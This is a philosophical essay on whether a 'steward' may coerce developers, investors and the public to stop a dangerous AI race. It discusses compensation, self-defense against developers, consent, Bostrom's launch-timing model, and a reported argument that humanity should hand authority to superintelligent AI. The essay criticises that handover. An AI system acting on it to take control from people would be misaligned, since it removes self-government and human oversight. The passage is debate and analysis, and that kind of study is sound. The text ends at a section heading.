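In a footnote to his 2001 article, Wellman admits that citizenship is often a heavy burden, but says that its benefits are greater still, and that once we subtract them the remaining burden no longer seems unreasonable. The woman who gives up her part of the bus gets a seat worth much more than that part. Klosko replies that Wellman is now justifying coercion by its benefits to the person coerced. In the same article, Wellman had rejected the principle of fairness as a basis for obligation because nobody may justify coercion "by merely citing the benefits for the coercee".

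Wellman replies that a benefit can reduce someone's burden without being the reason for imposing it, and that pointing this out is not paternalistic. Suppose firefighters break Cathy's fence to reach a burning house next door, and putting out the fire also saves hers. They broke the fence for the neighbor's sake and would have done so even if her house had been in no danger. But if she complains about the fence, it seems fair to mention that they saved her house.

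This works for Cathy because she wanted her house saved. The rugged individualist in the book by Wellman and Simmons doesn't want what the state gives her. If the state subtracts from her burden a benefit she would rather not have, it decides for her what is good for her, and Klosko's complaint applies again. If it subtracts nothing, Wellman must show that her whole burden is reasonable.

In his 2004 article, Klosko argues that if people's need for security is evident enough to justify making a man called Grey pay for his neighbors' protection, we can presume that Grey needs it too. That would help Wellman subtract the benefit to Grey from the burden on him, but it would also weaken Wellman's reason for rejecting fairness. Klosko would keep both fairness and rescue as principles. He thinks fairness can support heavy demands, because it ordinarily sets no limit on how much people can be required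 to give up, while rescue can support help for people who give nothing in return.

Subtracting what a steward gives back from what it takes causes another problem when the danger is extinction. Almost any loss is better than dying, so a steward could take someone's house, savings and ten years of labor and still say that she was better off. The cost condition would then protect hardly anyone. A steward therefore needs some limit on what it takes, regardless of what it gives back.

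### One training run, counted twice

Suppose, with invented figures, that a steward orders a private AI company to stop a large training run, at a gross cost to the company's owners of $5 billion in expected profits. The founder owns a fifth of the company and loses $1 billion. The other $4 billion is split equally among 10,000 investors, who lose $400,000 each.

The owners also become safer. Suppose each of them values a one-percentage-point reduction in their own risk of death at $100,000, and this order alone achieves that. An investor's net loss is then $300,000. If the steward also stops every rival's run and the risk falls by five points in all, each owner gains safety worth $500,000. An investor is now $100,000 better off, while the founder is still down $999.5 million. Together, the owners are ahead by $500,000, so the steward could truthfully announce that they had gained overall.

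That wouldn't answer the founder. The cost condition protects people one at a time, and the investors' gains don't make her loss any smaller.

The company could also object to subtracting all five points. If it alone had carried on, it would still have received four of them from its rivals' restraint, so its own sacrifice added only one. A taxpayer could say the same, since she would be almost as safe if everyone else paid and she didn't. Subtracting all five points shows that the scheme as a whole is good for an investor, but not that her own contribution is a small sacrifice.

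The founder may also believe that her training run is perfectly safe, and therefore that she gains nothing from the rescue. The steward could use its own estimate of the danger instead, which seems less paternalistic than overruling the individualist, because the founder wants to live and disagrees only about a fact. But a steward that exaggerated the danger would then also exaggerate how much it was helping the people it coerced.

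It would be better without the subtraction. A founder who loses $1 billion and still has another billion has suffered far less than someone who loses an arm. Even a very large financial loss can be reasonable to impose if it leaves someone able to live much as before. An investor who loses her home has a stronger complaint than the founder, although she has lost far less money.

### What the hiker owes

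Someone who imposes a reasonable burden on another person can still owe them compensation. Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, imagines a backpacker caught in a mountain blizzard who finds a locked, unoccupied cabin. He smashes a window, shelters there for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg says the backpacker is surely justified and surely must pay for the damage afterward.

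To explain why, Feinberg uses the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a right, which is acting against it, and violating a right, which is acting against it wrongly. The hiker infringes the owner's property right without violating it. Feinberg objects to the alternative view that property rights have a built-in exception for emergencies, because the hiker would then have taken nothing to which the owner had a right, and so would owe her nothing. Any money he sent her because he felt sorry for her would be charity.

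Wellman's wording supports two readings. In 2001 he wrote that other people's peril can "limit" our rights, which suggests an exception to those rights. In 2005 he wrote that Amy's peril "outweighs" Cathy's dominion over her affairs, which suggests that Cathy still has a right and that Beth should pay for the gas. The second reading fits the apologetic note in his earlier version of the case, since nobody needs to apologize for taking what the owner had no right to keep.

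Lawyers disagree about whether someone who destroys property to save a life must pay for it. Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, argues that he owes nothing, provided that neither he nor the person he saves was at fault in creating the danger. Writers who disagree often cite a Minnesota case from 1910, in which a steamship's crew kept it tied to a dock during a storm, replacing the ropes as they broke. The court thought the crew had acted prudently but made the ship's owners pay $500 for damage to the dock. Christie points out that the crew was saving a ship rather than lives.

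He prefers *Mouse's Case*, decided in England in 1609. A ferry barge on the Thames was in danger of sinking in a storm, and a passenger threw another passenger's belongings overboard. The court held that the passenger who threw them owed nothing. If the ferryman had overloaded the barge, the owner could recover the loss from him, but if the storm alone was to blame, everyone had to bear his own loss.

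Christie may well be right about what the courts have held, but *Mouse's Case* is a poor guide to the cabin case. Mr. Mouse was on the barge and survived because his things went overboard, whereas the owner of the cabin gained nothing from the fire in her grate. A steward might argue that everyone on earth is in Mr. Mouse's position, and so refuse to compensate anyone. But even among people who share a danger, it seems unfair for one to bear the whole loss. Christie notes that modern admiralty law avoids this result by making the owners of the ship and all the cargo share the cost of whatever the crew threw overboard. Under that rule, people who saved only their lives pay nothing.

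A steward could adopt a similar rule. If it took chips worth $50 million from a university that endangered nobody, it could pay for them and share the cost among eight billion people. Each would owe less than a cent, and the steward could exempt those who own almost nothing. If careless developers had caused the emergency, they should pay first, like a ferryman who overloaded his barge, and so should a steward that had helped to start the race.

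A reliable promise to pay would also affect how much the steward may take. If Beth can replace Cathy's wrecked car within days, Cathy is only inconvenienced. But if the steward silences a researcher for ten years, repaying her salary won't give her back the career she would have had.

### When the coerced person is the danger

Cathy and the owner of the cabin had nothing to do with the emergency. Renzo (2011), in *State Legitimacy and Self-Defence*, argues that people in the state of nature do create its dangers, because they live near one another and accept no common rules. He accuses Wellman of treating these dangers as if they existed "out there", like bad weather from which a kind stranger might rescue us. Someone who refuses to join a reasonably just state exposes her neighbors to these dangers, and Renzo thinks the neighbors may coerce her in self-defense. He hopes this will persuade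 libertarians who deny any duty to help others but accept a duty not to harm them.

In Renzo's main example, 20 people are in a lifeboat far from land. Fifteen want to row, but the other five refuse because they believe the current will carry the boat ashore in time. They are wrong. The 15 could reach land if the five weren't aboard, but with their added weight the boat is too heavy for the 15 to row alone. Renzo concludes that the five threaten the 15, without meaning to, and that the 15 may force them to row. This holds even if their mistake is honest, because honesty affects only how much we should blame them. He contrasts this with breaking into a cottage to avoid freezing, where the danger doesn't come from the owner.

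If racing developers are more like the five than like Cathy, a steward may do more to them. Suppose that Cathy is driving her car straight at Amy. If nothing gentler will stop her, Beth may ram the car, whether or not Cathy can afford the repairs. Force in self-defense must still be necessary and proportionate, but proportionality depends on the harm prevented, so a great deal of force may be proportionate against someone who endangers millions of people. Feinberg thinks that we owe nothing to the heirs of an aggressor whom we kill in self-defense. By the same reasoning, if a founder's training run endangered everyone, the steward who stopped it would not have to compensate her for the billion she lost.

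Thomson thinks that people should compensate an innocent threat, meaning someone who endangers others through no fault of her own. A founder who had obeyed the law and taken every known precaution would fall between an aggressor and an innocent threat, because she chose to start the run. It might be fair to refund part of what she had already spent on it, but not to compensate her for the profits she hoped to make by continuing.

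This defense can fail if the steward is mistaken. Renzo says that if the 15 had been wrong about the current, they would have had no right to force anyone to row, though they might have had an excuse. His example contains no probabilities, but with AI the parties are arguing about a risk. Someone who plays Russian roulette with another person's head surely threatens her even if the chamber is empty, so a run with a 10 percent chance of disaster could be a threat even if it would have ended well. But if the run was never dangerous, a steward that stopped it had at best an excuse.

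This argument is based on defense rather than rescue, so it has the same limit as Simmons's view of emergencies and gives the steward no authority over people who threaten nobody. If the steward itself trains dangerous AI to win the race, others may stop it for the same reason.

Defense can also harm people who threaten nobody. Feinberg borrows Thomson's example of an attacker who ties a child to the front of his tank. The intended victim has nowhere to hide, so he fires an antitank gun and kills both the attacker and the child. Feinberg thinks the man is justified and owes nothing for killing the attacker, but must somehow make amends to the child's parents. A cleaner on the night shift at a data center could be in the child's position if a steward attacked the building. The samaritan principle could not justify her death, since death is not a reasonable burden to impose on a bystander.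 Defense might justify it, but only if the danger was as immediate as the tank. Christie denies that a private person may ever intentionally kill one innocent person to save several others. A company could reply that it intended to destroy the chips and not to kill her, but it would still have killed her.

### Who is a threat in an AI race?

Renzo's test is whether someone is responsible for a threat of unjust harm to others through a choice she made without adequate justification. He wasn't writing about AI, but the test can apply to the people in an AI race.

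A developer that trains the most dangerous models is the clearest threat. It could stop, and others are in danger because it doesn't. A company that builds modest translation software is a bystander, even if it calls itself an AI company. So a steward that closed both would need a separate justification for closing the translation company. Even within a dangerous project, the executive who approves the training run has far more responsibility than the person who runs the cafeteria.

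Chip makers are harder to classify, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a hospital's scanners. A shopkeeper who sells kitchen knives isn't a threat merely because a customer might commit murder, but she shares responsibility if she sells a knife to someone who has told her he plans to kill with it. A steward could therefore stop a chip maker from supplying a project that the company knew was dangerous. Seizing the whole factory would take much more from the company and would also deprive harmless customers of chips. To do that, the steward would have to satisfy the cost condition and pay compensation.

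An investor who controls a company's board and pushes it to go faster is a threat, but a retired teacher whose pension fund holds a few of its shares is not, because she has almost no influence over the company. She may still lose money when the steward stops the company, but this loss needs little justification of its own. Police who take away a reckless taxi driver's keys don't owe interest to the man who lent him money. It would be different if the steward emptied the teacher's pension fund to pay for its own data centers.

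Ordinary users contribute even less. A student who pays a monthly fee for help with her essays provides a tiny part of a developer's income, and the race would go on if she canceled. Together, millions of users do help pay for the race. But Renzo concedes that a state may not subject people to its authority on grounds of self-defense if it can do its work without doing so. By analogy, if a steward can end the danger by stopping a few training runs, users are bystanders, and the steward can't justify controlling them by calling them a threat.

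A steward may not need to stop every threat. Renzo considers a lifeboat with 20 people aboard that needs 18 rowers, but five people refuse to row. The other 15 may demand three people's worth of rowing, either by choosing three of the five by lot or by making each of the five do three-fifths of a share. Suppose five companies are racing, and the danger would pass if three of them stopped. The steward could choose the three by lot and make the other two share their losses. Or it could limit each company to two-fifths of the computing power it had planned to use, if training runs of that size were safe. It couldn't just close the three companies it liked least, especially if it owned one of the others.

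### People outside the steward's community

Even someone who threatens nobody may have a duty to help a person in need. In *Social Samaritan Justice*, Valentini asks when others may enforce that duty. When Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, Glenda Moore's car got stuck on Staten Island and the current pulled her two small sons away. She knocked on several doors, but nobody helped, and both boys died. New York law did not require the neighbors to help. Yet three months later, Congress set aside $51 billion in aid for the hurricane's victims, which required even distant taxpayers to contribute.

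Valentini thinks the law should require both kinds of help. She distinguishes duties of justice, which others may enforce without wronging anyone, from duties of beneficence, which give nobody a right to be helped. Being able to help someone with little sacrifice doesn't by itself create a duty of justice, because most people could help countless strangers just as easily, and no particular stranger is entitled to their help. Humanity as a whole can't owe the help because it isn't organized enough to have duties, but a state is. Its citizens impose common rules on one another, so they must arrange those rules to protect everyone's freedom, which includes helping people who are in need through no recklessness of their own. A neighbor who took Moore in would have been acting partly on the state's behalf.

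On this view, a government could tax its citizens to pay for protecting one another from an AI catastrophe without wronging them, if the cost was reasonable. A private steward could not do this as easily, because the right to help is a right against the state. A company that collected the money on its own initiative would be claiming to act for a state that had not asked it to.

Between independent countries, Valentini recognizes only duties of beneficence toward people in need. If an American steward needed chips for its defenses and took them from a New Zealand university that endangered nobody, it would be forcing foreigners to be generous. Valentini allows that this can be the lesser evil in an extreme emergency, but it would still violate their rights, and the steward would owe them compensation. So in an emergency, a border might affect what the steward owes more than what it is permitted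 to take.

This can seem arbitrary, because it would be strange to think that the neighbors would have owed less to an Australian tourist in Moore's place. Valentini replies that the neighbors would still have had a duty of beneficence, which others might rightly enforce. She adds that countries today are seldom fully independent. If an American company's logging foreseeably caused disastrous rainy seasons in Bangladesh, the company would owe the victims help as a matter of justice. Similarly, a laboratory in New Zealand that endangered people in Kenya could not object that the Kenyans were foreigners.

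Valentini also thinks that common rules, such as those of global finance, can create duties of justice between countries, and the trade in chips and AI services might do so too. But if a steward claimed that this connection was close enough to make Kenyans pay for protecting Americans, it would have to accept that Kenyans were also entitled to protection at American expense. Valentini holds that people who need rescue because of their own recklessness must compensate those who were forced to help. If reckless developers were among the people the chips saved, the university in New Zealand could claim compensation from them.

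## What may be imposed on the people being rescued?

In an AI rescue, nearly everyone would be in both Amy's position and Cathy's. A nurse in Lisbon, for example, would escape the catastrophe but have to live with whatever the steward did to prevent it. She might prefer the risks of the race.

The nurse's preference matters because, as Klosko notes, Wellman avoids paternalism by letting a state coerce each person only for the sake of others. A steward could likewise say that it was coercing her to protect her neighbors, but her neighbors may not want its protection either.

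### If Amy won't get in

Someone can want to be rescued and still reject the terms. Suppose Amy wants to live, but the only hospital nearby keeps its patients for ten years. She knows this and refuses to go. Beth may no longer take Cathy's car, because Amy won't get in and Cathy would lose the use of it for nothing.

Beth shouldn't give up at the first refusal. If Amy thinks her seizure was only a migraine, Beth may argue with her, and perhaps hold her back for a minute until she understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism raises the question of how to balance concern for someone's welfare against respect for her right to decide. When a refusal rests on a simple mistake, telling the truth serves both. A steward that thinks the public underestimates the danger should likewise begin by publishing its evidence.

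Refusals are more complicated when people's fates depend on each other. Two climbers rope themselves together on a dangerous route, and if one falls she will probably drag the other down. A ranger can't justify stopping them by saying he is protecting each from the other, because each has accepted the danger the other poses. He would be protecting both from their own choice, which is paternalism. If a third climber on the rope wants to go back down, he has a much better reason to step in, because the other two have no right to make her go on.

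A steward is in the ranger's position. It can justify coercion by citing the danger to people who want to be rescued or can't speak for themselves, but not the danger to people who understand the risk and accept it. Wellman's rugged individualist has to put up with a state because most of her neighbors would hate to live without one. If everyone in a valley were a rugged individualist and none had children, a would-be government would have a much weaker case.

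A steward couldn't save only the willing, so people who refused rescue would survive too. They could hardly complain about surviving, but they could complain about the burdens the rescue placed on them. The steward couldn't discount that complaint by counting the safety they had refused as a benefit to them.

### When the patient can be asked

Doctors normally need a patient's consent, even for treatment that would do a lot of good. The main exception is an emergency. If an unconscious patient is bleeding to death, a doctor may operate without her consent. The details vary between countries, but the exception usually applies only when the patient can't decide, waiting would endanger her life or health, nobody entitled to decide for her can be reached, and the doctor knows of no refusal. It covers only treatment that can't wait. A surgeon who notices a harmless cyst while repairing an artery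 should leave it alone until the patient wakes up.

The usual explanation is that nearly anyone would agree to the treatment if she could, much as German law presumes what an absent neighbor would want. Evidence can defeat that presumption. If the patient carries a signed card refusing blood transfusions, the doctor should not give her blood, even if she may die without it.

If a dangerous AI will escape within the hour, the public is much like an unconscious patient who can't be asked for consent, and a steward may stop the AI first and explain afterward. With a year's warning, this exception doesn't apply, because legislatures can debate the plan and people can vote on it. The public keeps its right to refuse even if many voters are distracted or badly informed, just as an inattentive patient keeps her right to refuse surgery. A steward that kept the danger secret could not fairly say that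 there had been no chance to ask, because it would be like a doctor who sedates a patient to avoid an argument and then cites her unconsciousness.

Unlike a patient, a public has no single answer when asked for consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should try to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers, but AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

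Yet Häggström doubts that medical consent can work for whole societies. If everyone had a veto, no large project could go ahead, but if less than unanimity is enough, some people bear the risk without consenting. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He is writing about companies that build dangerous AI, but a universal veto would also block a steward that wanted to stop them. Some people will have to live with a decision they rejected whether or not the steward acts.

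### What Americans have asked for

Nobody has yet held such an election, but there are polls. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults conducted by the AP-NORC polling center in late September 2026. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 27 percent thought the pace was about right. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said too fast. About eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

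This doesn't give a steward a mandate, because someone who thinks the music next door is too loud hasn't asked you to break in and unplug it. Americans also disagree about whom they would ask. Labow reports that 31 percent approved of how President Trump was handling AI. Twenty-three percent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. In an earlier Fox News poll, eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach to AI, but they split over who should oversee it, with 28 percent choosing the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. An AI system seeking to be the steward would face a further problem, since many people want humans in control. Both polls covered only the United States.

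The polls suggest that a steward that only slowed AI down would not be defying most Americans. But this makes coercion without authorization harder to defend, because a public that already wants a slowdown might get one from its legislature.

Roussel and colleagues cite the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, along with "strong public buy-in". Public buy-in is a condition for building superintelligence, not for stopping it, so a steward that halted everyone else's work and then built its own superintelligence would need public support even by the standards of people who want to end the race.

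### Cures that come too late

A rescue could harm even the people who want it in four ways. The benefits of AI could come later or never. People could lose some of their power to govern themselves. They would depend on a steward that might blunder or abuse its position. And they might have to live by the steward's values.

People could die because of a delay if advanced AI would have cured their diseases. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to calculate how soon people alive today should want superintelligence. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it now has a probability x of killing everyone, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years from launching and 40 from never launching. Launching gives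 them more expected years unless x is above about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold falls to 33 percent. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

People could also launch later, when it is safer. Suppose the risk is 10 percent now and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by one percentage point, to 9 percent, but in Bostrom's model about 2.5 percent of people die in the meantime, so it is better to launch at once. If research halves the risk each year, the first year's wait removes five points and is worthwhile. The best time to launch, in years from now, is

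t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the initial risk, r is the continuous rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. When research halves the risk each year, r is 0.693, and people should wait about 1.6 years, until the risk is down to about 3.4 percent.

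Bostrom finds that long waits make sense only if the risk starts very high and research is neither very fast nor very slow. An initial risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year justifies a wait of 9.4 years. Waits get longer if people care less about the distant future, and shorter if superintelligence would make life much better as well as longer. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a finished system, so he favors reaching that stage quickly and then perhaps pausing, often for months or a few years, before deploying it.

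The model's estimate of the deaths caused by a short delay seems too high. A death rate of 2.5 percent would mean 200 million deaths a year, but 170,000 a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. People may have 40 years left on average, but they mostly die toward the end of those years rather than at an even rate. Even on the generous assumption that superintelligence would end all those deaths immediately, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points, as a reduction from 10 to 9 percent narrowly would.

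That average hides large differences between people. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. By Bostrom's formula, someone with eight years left should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about four years. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay for society as a whole. A steward's pause would be worst for people who have little time left, and those who died during it couldn't be compensated. The pause might also never end. Bostrom points out that the people who decide are seldom very old or very sick, so each new group may have its own reasons to wait a little longer.

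In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today, and counts their well-being while mostly ignoring what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks it would be a kind of paternalism to answer that people misunderstand their own preferences. He wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

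A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly complained that the comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that one can analyze her options without settling who should choose. That seems right, and it means that neither a company that wants to race nor a steward that wants to delay can get authority from his numbers. If gambling with people's lives because they ought to want more years is paternalistic, so is denying them a cure because they ought to be more cautious.

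### Sixty people who accept the risk and forty who don't

Suppose there are 100 adults in the world. Sixty accept a 10 percent risk of catastrophe to get the benefits of AI sooner, and 40 do not. Waiting ten years would remove the risk, but eight people would die during the wait from diseases that AI would have cured. Seven of the eight are among the 60, because sick people have more reason to accept the risk.

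| Expected deaths | Among the 60 | Among the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Wait ten years | 7 | 1 | 8 |

Each group does better under the policy it prefers. If the 60 go ahead, they impose a 10 percent chance of death on each of the 40. If the 40 stop them, perhaps with a steward's help, they impose a delay that seven of the 60 won't survive.

Each of those seven will certainly die if everyone waits, while a healthy objector faces only a 10 percent risk from a launch. That may give her the strongest complaint, but the cure she wants endangers other people. If the only hospital machine that could save her had a one-in-ten chance of exploding and killing everyone in the building, she could gamble with her own life, but surely the other patients could unplug it. Similarly, Beth couldn't impose a 10 percent chance of death on Cathy to save Amy. The samaritan principle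 therefore gives the people who want to launch no right to endanger the 40, even if they call the launch a rescue of the sick.

So a steward may act for the 40, but it has to justify its actions by the danger to them. It would be preventing four expected deaths without consent, not ten. It also couldn't justify keeping the sick from a cure that endangered nobody, such as a drug found by an AI system that could do little else.

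A vote wouldn't fully settle the matter. On most subjects, 40 people who lose a vote should give way to the 60 who win it, but a majority can't normally ask a minority to accept a 10 percent chance of death. The case would be much harder if 99 people accepted the risk and one refused, because she could keep a cure from everyone else unless they were allowed to gamble with her life. Häggström's solid majority would allow the gamble, which may have to be accepted to avoid giving every person a veto.

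The 60 have also accepted the risk only once. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept for the benefits of AI, and puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model, because the risks add up. Extinction would become more likely than not after 35 releases at 2 percent each, or after seven at 10 percent each.

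Now suppose that the 100 adults have 30 children. Parents can accept risky surgery for a sick child, but they can't risk a healthy child's life to live longer themselves. Healthy children therefore belong with the 40, whatever their parents think. If all 30 are healthy, a launch would endanger 70 people who hadn't accepted the risk, or for whom nobody could rightly accept it. Bostrom thinks that concern for family roughly cancels out, because grandparents want to protect their grandchildren and the young want their grandparents to live. He may be right about what people want, but a grandchild's wish for her grandfather to live doesn't entitle him to risk her life.

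It is odd to speak of rescuing people who don't exist yet, since after an extinction they would never be born. Bostrom leaves them out of his calculation, though he notes that in 2003 he showed how counting them could justify even very long delays. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that leaving out future people would have led earlier generations to stake everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another doubted that most people care so much about the distant future, citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when the question was put to them plainly.

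Counting future people fully would also give a steward far too much power. Häggström cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on earth in the future. A steward that removed a one-in-a-million risk of extinction could then claim to have saved ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people now alive. The cost condition blocks this argument because it limits what each living person must bear, no matter how many others would benefit. But some future people will be born whatever happens, and those born under a steward would live with its decisions without having had a chance to refuse. They therefore count among the people it coerces as well as those it protects.

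### Handing over control

People could also lose self-government, and some may think they should willingly give up part of it. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. They reason that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to driving, arguing that people should drive much less if self-driving cars prove safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke publicly against such a handover without naming Anthropic.

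Amodei rejected the idea too. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported the same day that he said people should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, adds that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. A central authority may decide more efficiently, but that doesn't justify giving up self-determination. Amodei also distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its original report. Castro notes that Altman's position resembles Amodei's, so the executives may disagree less about the principle than their remarks suggest.

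The argument for handing over control has the same form as Wellman's, since a bad driver endangers other people as well as herself. The argument works for driving because people largely agree on what makes it safe and can count the crashes. Governing also involves deciding how much safety is worth, since a government could prevent every road death by closing every road. An AI's superb record of preventing disasters would not show that it knew how much freedom people should give up to avoid them. The record would be a good reason to give it particular tasks, provided that people could take them back.

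Mills reports that Amodei has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. On this view, self-government is valuable apart from its results. Most people treat their own lives this way, and wouldn't let a wiser uncle choose their spouse even if he had chosen well for everyone else in the family.

Taken literally, Amodei's "never" is stricter than Wellman's theory, which lets Beth sacrifice a little of Cathy's self-determination for Amy's security by taking the car. Amodei also seems to mean democratic approval by "legitimacy", whereas Wellman means only permission to coerce. If nobody may ever trade self-determination or legitimacy for security, a company without authorization couldn't spend even an hour stopping an AI escaping from a rival's data center, which seems too strict. But if Amodei means that nobody should trade away self-government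 as a whole, Wellman could agree, because losing that is much more like losing an arm than losing a car for the afternoon.

People might also lose control while keeping their parliaments. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years people may no longer understand finance, politics or science. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a paper from June 2026, argues that people in a democracy must be able to challenge important decisions through recognized procedures. It treats this requirement as a limit on which solutions are acceptable, not as something to weigh against efficiency. Legislators who can't follow a steward's reasoning can't properly challenge the resulting decisions, even if they keep their right to vote on them.

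Bostrom is more hopeful in his replies to comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He suggests that AI could help people by explaining the world better, and points out that most technology is already a black box to most of its users. But people can decide not to buy a phone without knowing how it works, and under a steward they might not be able to decline a technology.

### Depending on the steward

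A third burden is exposure to the steward's mistakes. Suppose that ten companies each provide medical AI to a tenth of the world's patients, and that each system has a 1 percent chance of developing a dangerous fault in a given year. If a steward replaces them all with one equally reliable system, the average patient's chance of encountering a fault stays the same, but a fault would reach everyone at once. It would be harder to notice, because doctors would have no unaffected patients for comparison, and they would have no rival system to switch to.

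A steward who makes no mistakes can still do great harm by abusing its power. Bostrom warns that a pause could go wrong if a strong enforcement apparatus pushes the world toward totalitarianism. He also warns that a pause with a national security exception could move AI work into the military, where there would be less democratic oversight and more risk of a coup.

A steward has to count these dangers when it estimates how much safer it makes people. Suppose it would cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 2 percent but create a 5 percent risk of lasting tyranny. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad tyranny is compared with death. A woman who grew up under a dictatorship may judge this differently from the steward's engineers. She has a better claim than they do to make that judgment for herself, just as a patient may refuse an operation because she doesn't trust the surgeon.

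### Living by the steward's values

Even a competent and honest steward would have to decide what its AI was for. Mills cites a 2024 essay in which Amodei described a possible future economy where AI systems distribute resources based on what they think it makes sense to reward in people. Amodei noted that those judgments could derive from human values.

Suppose the nurse in Lisbon wants to quit and restore old boats. The AI ranks nursing higher, so her income falls by half. Nobody has forbidden her to work on boats, and most people may well agree with the AI's ranking. But in a market she would need only a few customers who loved old boats, whereas under this system she would have to persuade the AI or whoever chose its values.

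Even if the nurse eventually thanks the steward, her thanks are poor evidence that the intervention was worthwhile if the steward shaped what she wants. A patient's thanks are usually good evidence that an operation was worthwhile, but not if the surgeon operated on the part of the brain that produces gratitude. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* argues that people form many of their wants through dealing with others, so an AI system that satisfies wants it helped to create may be shaping people more than serving them. If the nurse says after ten years that she is glad she gave up on boats, the AI may have helped her see what mattered to her, or it may have worn her down.

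Parents and schools also shape what people want, but there are many of them, they disagree, and children grow up and meet people who were raised differently. Under a single steward, everyone might grow up with the same influence. The steward could reduce this problem by asking people what they want before its AI becomes part of their lives, and by letting some communities live without that AI, so that people who live with it could see what they were missing.

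## Would anyone have a duty to obey the steward?

Even a steward that asks people what they want will sometimes order them to do things they don't want to do. If it meets Wellman's conditions, it is permitted to force them, but it doesn't follow that they would be wrong to resist. A boxer is permitted to hit his opponent, but the opponent has no duty to stand still. Likewise, a steward might be justified in shutting down a laboratory even if the engineers did nothing wrong by moving their chips to another building the night before.

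A steward with only a permission to coerce would have to watch everyone, because people would have no reason to comply when they could get away with refusing. If people had a duty to obey, the conscientious ones would comply even when no one was watching.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), no account of how people acquire a duty to obey is widely accepted. Maltais explains in *Political obligations in a sea of tyranny and crushing poverty* that people who have this duty must do what the state requires because the state requires it. So a founder who abandons a training run because it might kill people isn't obeying the steward, even if the steward has forbidden the run. She would be obeying if she sent in a monthly report on her harmless runs just because the steward had asked for one.

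### The twentieth person on the rope

A state can survive without any one person's taxes, so Wellman uses fairness to divide the duty of rescue among its citizens. Suppose 20 people are hauling a stranger up a cliff on a rope, and 19 would be enough. If one of them only pretends to pull, the stranger is no worse off, but the others have to pull harder. Wellman thinks people who disobey the law treat their fellow citizens in much the same way.

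Someone might accept that she owes a share of the work but want to choose how to contribute. Renzo suggests that she could give to a charity such as Oxfam, support another country's institutions, or help her own country in some way other than obeying its laws. Wellman replies that lawlessness is a coordination problem, which people can solve only if nearly all of them follow the same rules. One person could safely make her own arrangements only because her neighbors don't, so she would be claiming a freedom that she needs them not to have.

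The person on the rope owes her share because everyone there has a duty to save the stranger, even though she gets nothing from the rescue. The usual principle of fairness instead concerns benefits that a person receives. *Fairness Obligations and Non Acceptance of Benefits* gives the example of three neighbors who dig a well together. A fourth, who refused to help, later takes water and owes them something because he benefits from their work. Wellman needs the kind of fairness that rests on a shared duty, since he denies that the state may charge people for benefits they never asked for.

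### Five developers and ten million users

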